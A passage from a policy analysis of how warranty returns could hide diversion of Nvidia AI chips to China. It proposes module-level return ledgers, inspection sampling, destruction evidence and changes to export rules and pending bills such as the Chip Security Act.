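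A sudden drop in claims would be more informative than a low total. If a customer has made three claims a month for a year and then makes none for six months, the manufacturer already knows from the earlier claims that the fleet was running and that the customer used the warranty. The customer may have changed its maintenance contract, in which case it can produce the new one if asked. Nvidia could also follow up with field inspections and phone calls like those Morales describes.

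Partial diversion would be much harder to detect. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US and Singaporean scrutiny, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips were diverted. Tom's Hardware describes a similar gap between the company's declared data-centre capacity and its imports.

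If 1% of the GPUs fail each year and one failure in ten leads to a claim, the full 136,000 would produce about 136 claims a year, and the 86,000 left if 50,000 were missing would produce about 86. Chance alone wouldn't normally explain a difference that large. But a manufacturer that saw 86 claims couldn't tell from that number whether 50,000 chips were missing or the full fleet was failing at 0.63% a year, so counting the machines was a far better test.

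A smuggler who knew that a lack of warranty claims could attract an inspector might file some. The front company would need broken modules with the right serial numbers, and probably logs from the machines they came from. It could bring failed modules back from China, which would give customs officers another chance to find them, or keep some servers running at the declared site and claim only for those. Keeping 5% of a 4,096-chip fleet there would mean keeping 26 servers. At a 9% annual failure rate, those servers would have about 19 failures a year, more than enough to make the whole fleet look active.

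## How returns could be made auditable

A front company can match the number of warranty claims a real fleet would produce, but giving every module a consistent history would be much harder. An auditable return system would therefore track each module in a ledger that records who holds it, what state it is in, and what evidence supports the latest change.

### A ledger entry for each module

Each entry would contain the certificate for the key inside the processor, the board's serial number, the current holder and the site. It would also record which of seven states the module is in.

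| State | Evidence for entering it | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In service | The module answers a challenge in its declared server | Manufacturer or inspector |
| Failed | Error logs and a claim that names the module | Customer |
| In transit | A collection scan | Carrier |
| At depot | A technician opens the box and identifies the module | Depot |
| Refurbished | Test results and a list of the parts replaced | Depot |
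| Destroyed | A witnessed record of the crushed processor package | Depot or destruction firm |
| Unaccounted for | The deadline passes with no new entry | Automatic |

Wherever possible, the evidence should come from someone other than the customer. The manufacturer can't verify that a customer posted a module from the customer's claim alone, but the carrier and the depot keep their own records and have no obvious reason to cover for the customer.

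Suppose module A fails in a Malaysian data centre on 3 March. The manufacturer marks it as failed and ships module B. B's entry lists the same site and names A as the module it replaces. B counts as in service once it has answered a challenge there. The carrier collects A on 9 March, and a depot technician identifies it on 20 March. In June the depot sends the repaired A to a customer in Japan, and A's entry continues under the new holder. If A's serial number later turned up in Shanghai, an investigator would start with the Japanese customer, because the Malaysian customer had returned the module.

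If the depot had fitted a new processor to A's board, the entry would link the old serial number to the new key, and the old processor would have its own entry until someone destroyed it. Without that link, an authorised repair and an attempt to disguise a smuggled processor would look the same.

Nvidia already links each support case to the customer's account and lets customers track returns in an online portal. The ledger would also record the processor's identity and keep the entry open after the customer has a working replacement. If the extra steps took 20 minutes per exchange, a fleet of 10,000 chips with 600 exchanges a year would require 200 hours of extra work annually, or about five weeks for one person. At the H100's 2024 price, that fleet would be worth $320 million.

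Independent repair is a harder problem. If only authorised depots could make entries in the ledger, every outside repair would look like a custody gap, and Nvidia would gain more control over a market in which it competes with independent workshops. Many owners have good reasons to use these workshops, especially after the warranty ends. The ledger could let registered repairers look up a serial number and record their work. The lookup would also help them avoid servicing a smuggled chip, which US law prohibits if they know its history. A repairer in Japan might register on these terms, but a Shenzhen workshop that mostly repairs smuggled H100s would gain nothing by doing so.

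### Reconciling a fleet

Reconciliation means checking that the units supplied equal the units in service, returned, destroyed and unaccounted for. For an operator that starts the year with 10,000 modules and receives 600 replacements, the result might be:

10,000 + 600 = 10,000 in service + 540 returned + 40 certified destroyed + 20 unaccounted for

At the end of the year, 20 replacements, or one in 30, have no matching old module. Most of the 20 old modules might arrive in January and so not have been stolen, because about 16 failed modules are outstanding at any time when returns take ten days. The auditor should count modules still within the deadline as in transit and close the books a month after the end of the year. Any still missing then are worth asking about. If returns took 90 days, about 148 modules would be outstanding on 31 December, and the auditor would have to wait until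 spring to close the books.

Totals can also match when a customer returns the wrong module. They might keep module A and send in a broken module C bought from a scrap dealer. The depot would still receive 540 boxes, so the auditor would notice the swap only by comparing serial numbers, which would show that A is missing and that nobody filed a claim for C.

The least reliable number in the equation is the 10,000 in service, because the operator reports it. An operator that had secretly shipped 200 working modules to China could keep reporting them as in service, and the equation would still balance. To verify the number, someone has to count the machines or run a challenge-response test on the modules.

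*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, which can check where chips are. Neoclouds are companies that buy AI chips and rent out computing time. Nvidia gave no start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026). A check that accurate could show whether a chip was in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not whether it was in a data centre or a warehouse in the same city.

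Location tracking makes return records more useful, because a module that breaks stops reporting its location. In a fleet of 100,000 modules, technicians remove 1,000 to 9,000 each year because of faults, and these will stop reporting. A smuggler could hide a few hundred working modules among them by claiming they had failed. With a returns ledger, Nvidia could match each module that stops reporting to a box at a depot and investigate any without a match.

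Without that link to tracking, the missing modules would hardly justify an elaborate system. Under the generous assumptions used earlier, Nvidia's warranty spending in fiscal 2026 would cover about 100,000 replacement modules. If 20 in every 600 exchanges left a module unaccounted for, about 3,300 would go missing each year. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 233,000 smuggled chips a year. Even if all the missing modules ended up in China, they would add only 1.4% to that total, and many would be broken.

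### Checking that the right module came back

A depot can challenge every returned module that still has a working processor, and the answer will show at once whether it is the one in the claim. The rest need a physical inspection, which takes skilled labour, so the depot might inspect only a sample. If a share *p* of returns is false and an inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

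1 − (1 − p)^n

With 2% false returns and 100 inspections, this is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table gives the result for other combinations.

| Share of returns that are false | 50 inspected | 100 inspected | 300 inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |

The formula is for an unlimited number of returns. For the operator with 540 returns, a 2% false-return rate would mean 11 false returns, and the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 rises slightly, to about 90%. The formula also holds only if the inspector recognises every false return. If substitutes are good enough that the inspector misses half of them, the 87% falls to 63%. Finding nothing wrong in 100 inspections is still consistent with a false-return rate of up to about 3%, or 16 of this operator's modules.

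Inspections are cheap compared with the chips. Ensei, the repairer registered in Hong Kong, charges $350 to diagnose a module it can't fix. At that price, 100 inspections would cost $35,000, slightly more than the price of one H100 in 2024.

The depot can do better by focusing its inspections on modules with dead processors. A careful cheat would send these in because they can't answer a challenge. Suppose 100 of the 540 returns have dead processors and all 11 false returns are among them. Inspecting 30 of the 100 would find at least one false return about 98% of the time. For the cost of the original sample, the depot could inspect all 100.

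Sampling across all customers together is much less effective. If the same 11 false returns were among 10,000 returns from many companies, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. The depot should draw a separate sample for each large customer and sample more returns from those with overdue modules or dubious paperwork.

Nobody who handles the modules should choose the sample. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that an employee arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and a depot worker could do the same for a favoured customer. An outside auditor could pick entries from the ledger after the boxes arrive, so that neither the customer nor the depot knows in advance which modules will be examined.

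One false return doesn't prove fraud, since a technician with two dead modules on a bench can easily put the wrong one in the box. The sensible response is to inspect that customer's other returns. If the errors always leave the customer with a working module, they are probably deliberate.

### Late returns and evidence of destruction

Suppliers currently bill customers for failed modules they don't return, but a smuggler may see this as an ordinary purchase. A better sanction would be to stop sending replacements in advance, so that a customer with overdue modules would have to return each failed module before getting its replacement. An honest customer would have some downtime, but the supplier wouldn't have to accuse anyone. If missing modules exceeded a set share of the year's exchanges, perhaps 1%, the manufacturer could require an on-site count and tell BIS if the customer refused.

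The manufacturer should still accept modules returned late, so that a customer who finds a mislaid H100 can close the entry.

Access to its newest chips gives Nvidia stronger leverage than any warranty clause, because customers are competing for them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Nvidia could extend that condition to returns. A company that hopes to buy 5,000 Blackwell chips next year is unlikely to risk its place in the queue for a few old H100s, but this wouldn't deter a front company that plans to disappear.

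Evidence of destruction needs more attention than its share of the total suggests, because a false certificate would remove a module from the auditor's list of questions. The operator in the example has 40 modules certified as destroyed, twice as many as are unaccounted for. An end user's statement, which BIS's guide accepts, would be too weak as evidence. The record should identify the processor package before destruction, by a challenge if it still works and by its markings if it doesn't, and then show the same package crushed, since shredding only the circuit board would leave the restricted part intact.

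Destroying modules at the depot would be simplest. For customers who pay to keep failed parts, the engineer who fits the replacement could crush the old package on site while the customer watches. The customer would keep the fragments, and no scrap dealer could sell the module to a workshop.

### Who could run the ledger

Nvidia is the obvious candidate. It certifies the processors' keys, knows which modules it sold, and controls the supply of new ones. It has also been hiring for this kind of work, and recently announced a new compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Inspectors will carry out physical checks on site, according to the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. They could take a list of replacements and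 check whether each one is in the right server.

Most failed modules go back through a server maker, which knows the customer when Nvidia may not. Dell and Supermicro would therefore have to make entries in the ledger too, as would the depots and any independent repairers. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it would be checking. In a June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren asked Nvidia whether its audit committee had commissioned any independent evaluation of its export compliance, including by external auditors. The same question applies to returns. Nvidia could reasonably run the ledger, with server makers and depots supplying entries and an outside auditor choosing the samples.

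Unlike any company, BIS could compel companies to take part and could compare records from competing manufacturers. Most returns have nothing to do with smuggling, so it would be more useful to send BIS only the exceptions than to have it process every return. Exceptions would include modules missing after the deadline, modules recorded as destroyed that later respond to a challenge, and customers who refuse a count.

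Confidentiality is a serious objection to a shared ledger. An operator may not want competitors to know how many chips it has or how often they fail, and Dell won't want to hand its customer list to a supplier that also sells complete servers. However, Nvidia reportedly already requires neoclouds to name their customers and each one's capacity needs before it allocates any chips (The Information, relayed in Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). That information is more sensitive than what a returns ledger would hold, since the ledger wouldn't need to record who rents a chip or what they run on it.

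Companies could also keep their own records and answer narrow questions about them. A depot in Taiwan needs to know whether a serial number has an open claim and whether another company has reported it missing or destroyed, but not who the customer is. A service that answers only authorised queries, and limits how many each company can make, would be safer than a shared database of scrambled serial numbers. Serial numbers follow patterns, so someone could scramble every possible number and look for matches in the database.

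Researchers have proposed going further, with a government record of who owns advanced chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying limits on AI training, proposes that a government monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock. Such a registry would need to include repairs as well as sales. If 1% to 9% of the registered modules were replaced each year because of faults and the registry didn't record it, up to a quarter of its entries could be wrong after three years.

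### What export rules would need to add

BIS could start by adding AI chips to the special record-keeping rule in paragraph (c) of License Exception RPL, the exception for repairs. Exporters would then have to record where each repaired or replaced module was and certify that the old one was destroyed or returned. BIS could make this change without Congress.

Another part of RPL already requires serial numbers, though paragraph (c) doesn't. When certain firearms are brought into the United States for servicing under the exception, the importer must give customs officers a list of their makes, models, calibres, serial numbers and values. The rule, as published by BIS, requires the guns to leave within a year and the exporter to hand over the same documentation when they do, so customs can check that the same guns are leaving. An exporter returning a $32,000 AI module under RPL has no equivalent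 requirement.

For AI chips, BIS could require the serial numbers of both the failed module and its replacement, and replace the word "promptly" with a number of days. Thirty days would fit most suppliers' existing terms. BIS could also ask for regular reports of how many replacements each exporter sent and how many old modules hadn't come back. There is precedent for this, since RPL shipments of military items in the "600 series" already appear in annual or semi-annual reports to BIS.

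These changes would apply only to shipments that rely on RPL. A replacement sent to an ordinary customer in Taiwan needs no exception, so the new rule would not cover a false claim by a company like Flying Tiger. To cover such claims, BIS would have to extend its general record-keeping requirements to every replacement of a restricted chip abroad, whether or not the shipment needs a licence. Companies would probably resist this more strongly, because it would add paperwork to thousands of exchanges in countries where diversion is rare. BIS could limit the burden by asking only for the two serial numbers and the installation address, most of which suppliers already need to ship the part.

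### What the bills in Congress would do

The main tracking proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act. The Senate text introduced in May 2025 defined a chip security mechanism only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. Later drafts listed examples. Those in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, included periodic on-site audits or inventories, location checks based on signals to a trusted server, and periodic certifications by companies headquartered in the United States.

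The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the chip security bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The revised bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible, as far as practicable, to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

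The bill mentions repair in only one of its options. The July 2025 draft let a US company certify that it keeps "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of its chips, and the committee's version adds repair and disposal to that option. An American cloud company that chose it would presumably need to know where its failed modules went. But Commerce could choose location checks for everyone else, and a broken module can't respond to those. A replacement module sent abroad is also an export, so it would need its own security mechanism, but none of the listed options requires anyone to match it to the module it replaces.

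On-site inventories could fill that gap if inspectors included spares and failed modules. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, so that nobody can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman is a blogger and disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, because the dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have been much harder to prepare overnight.

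The bill is now close to becoming law. In July, Senator Banks's office carried a report that it would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that leaders expected to release the defence package within days. The wording on repair could still change.

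In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's decision two weeks later to make its own location tool compulsory for neoclouds is better evidence, and suggests that working chips can be tracked and that the remaining difficulty is with chips that are switched off or broken.

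Two other bills in the package have less to do with returns. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. In the House, Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed writing a licence requirement for AI chips into the export control statute. If the final law takes that form, its wording will determine whether exporters can still use RPL for replacements. The MATCH Act covers the servicing of chipmaking machines, and would require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines in China. Negotiators had earlier considered an outright ban, so Congress recognises that control over repairs gives it influence over equipment that has already been exported.

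The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would instead pay rewards to people who report export violations to BIS. According to the legislative tracker CongressDocket, the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day and has held it at the desk. The bill could help with returns even though it isn't about them. A depot technician who notices that one customer's dead modules always have remelted solder, or a clerk whose manager keeps approving late returns, may know more than sampling would reveal.

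### Which steps to take first

The table compares possible steps by the custody gap each would close. The cost ratings are rough judgements, because no company has published what such a system would cost.

| Step | Cost | Gap it would close | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the old and new serial numbers together | Low | Replacements with no link to the failed module | Someone swaps the labels |
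| Keep each case open until the old module arrives | Low | Modules forgotten after the customer gets a replacement | The wrong module arrives |
| Challenge returned modules at the depot | Low | Substitution of modules with working processors | Dead processors can't answer |
| End advance replacement for customers with overdue modules | Low | Customers paying to keep failed modules | A front company closes down |
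| Apply RPL's special records to AI chips | Low to moderate | Weak evidence of return or destruction | Shipments that don't need RPL |
| Inspect dead modules and witness destruction | Moderate | Broken stand-ins and false certificates | A corrupt inspector |
| Share a ledger among manufacturers, server makers and repairers | High | Returns that pass through several companies | Repairers who don't take part |
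| Count fleets at random and switch machines on | High | Working modules falsely reported as in service | Diversion between inspections |

The first three could begin with changes to forms and depot procedures, and together they would catch most careless substitutions. They would also show how large the problem is. If Nvidia matched every replacement to an old module for a year and found only a handful missing, it would have little reason to build a shared ledger for returns alone. The case for one would be much stronger if several customers each had dozens missing.

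Too much checking could make matters worse, because some customers would rather pay an independent workshop than wait for an audit, even if they have nothing to hide. In the example above, 20 modules are unaccounted for out of 600 exchanges. If stricter checks drove 4% of those exchanges to workshops outside the ledger, 24 repairs a year would go unrecorded, more than the 20 modules the checks were supposed to find. The depot should therefore send the replacement as quickly as before and do its checking afterwards. Free warranty service gives customers a good reason to stay in the system until the warranty ends. After that, Nvidia could offer a discount on a new module for every old one returned, which would also divert broken chips from scrap dealers.

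None of these steps would cover a chip already in China. Its owner will not enter it in a ledger, and the United States can't require a workshop in Shenzhen to report what it repairs. Better return records could reduce the supply of broken modules from abroad, and retiring the serial numbers of destroyed modules would make it harder to pass off a smuggled processor as lawful. But neither measure would stop a workshop from repairing H100s with a three-cent capacitor and parts from other smuggled modules.
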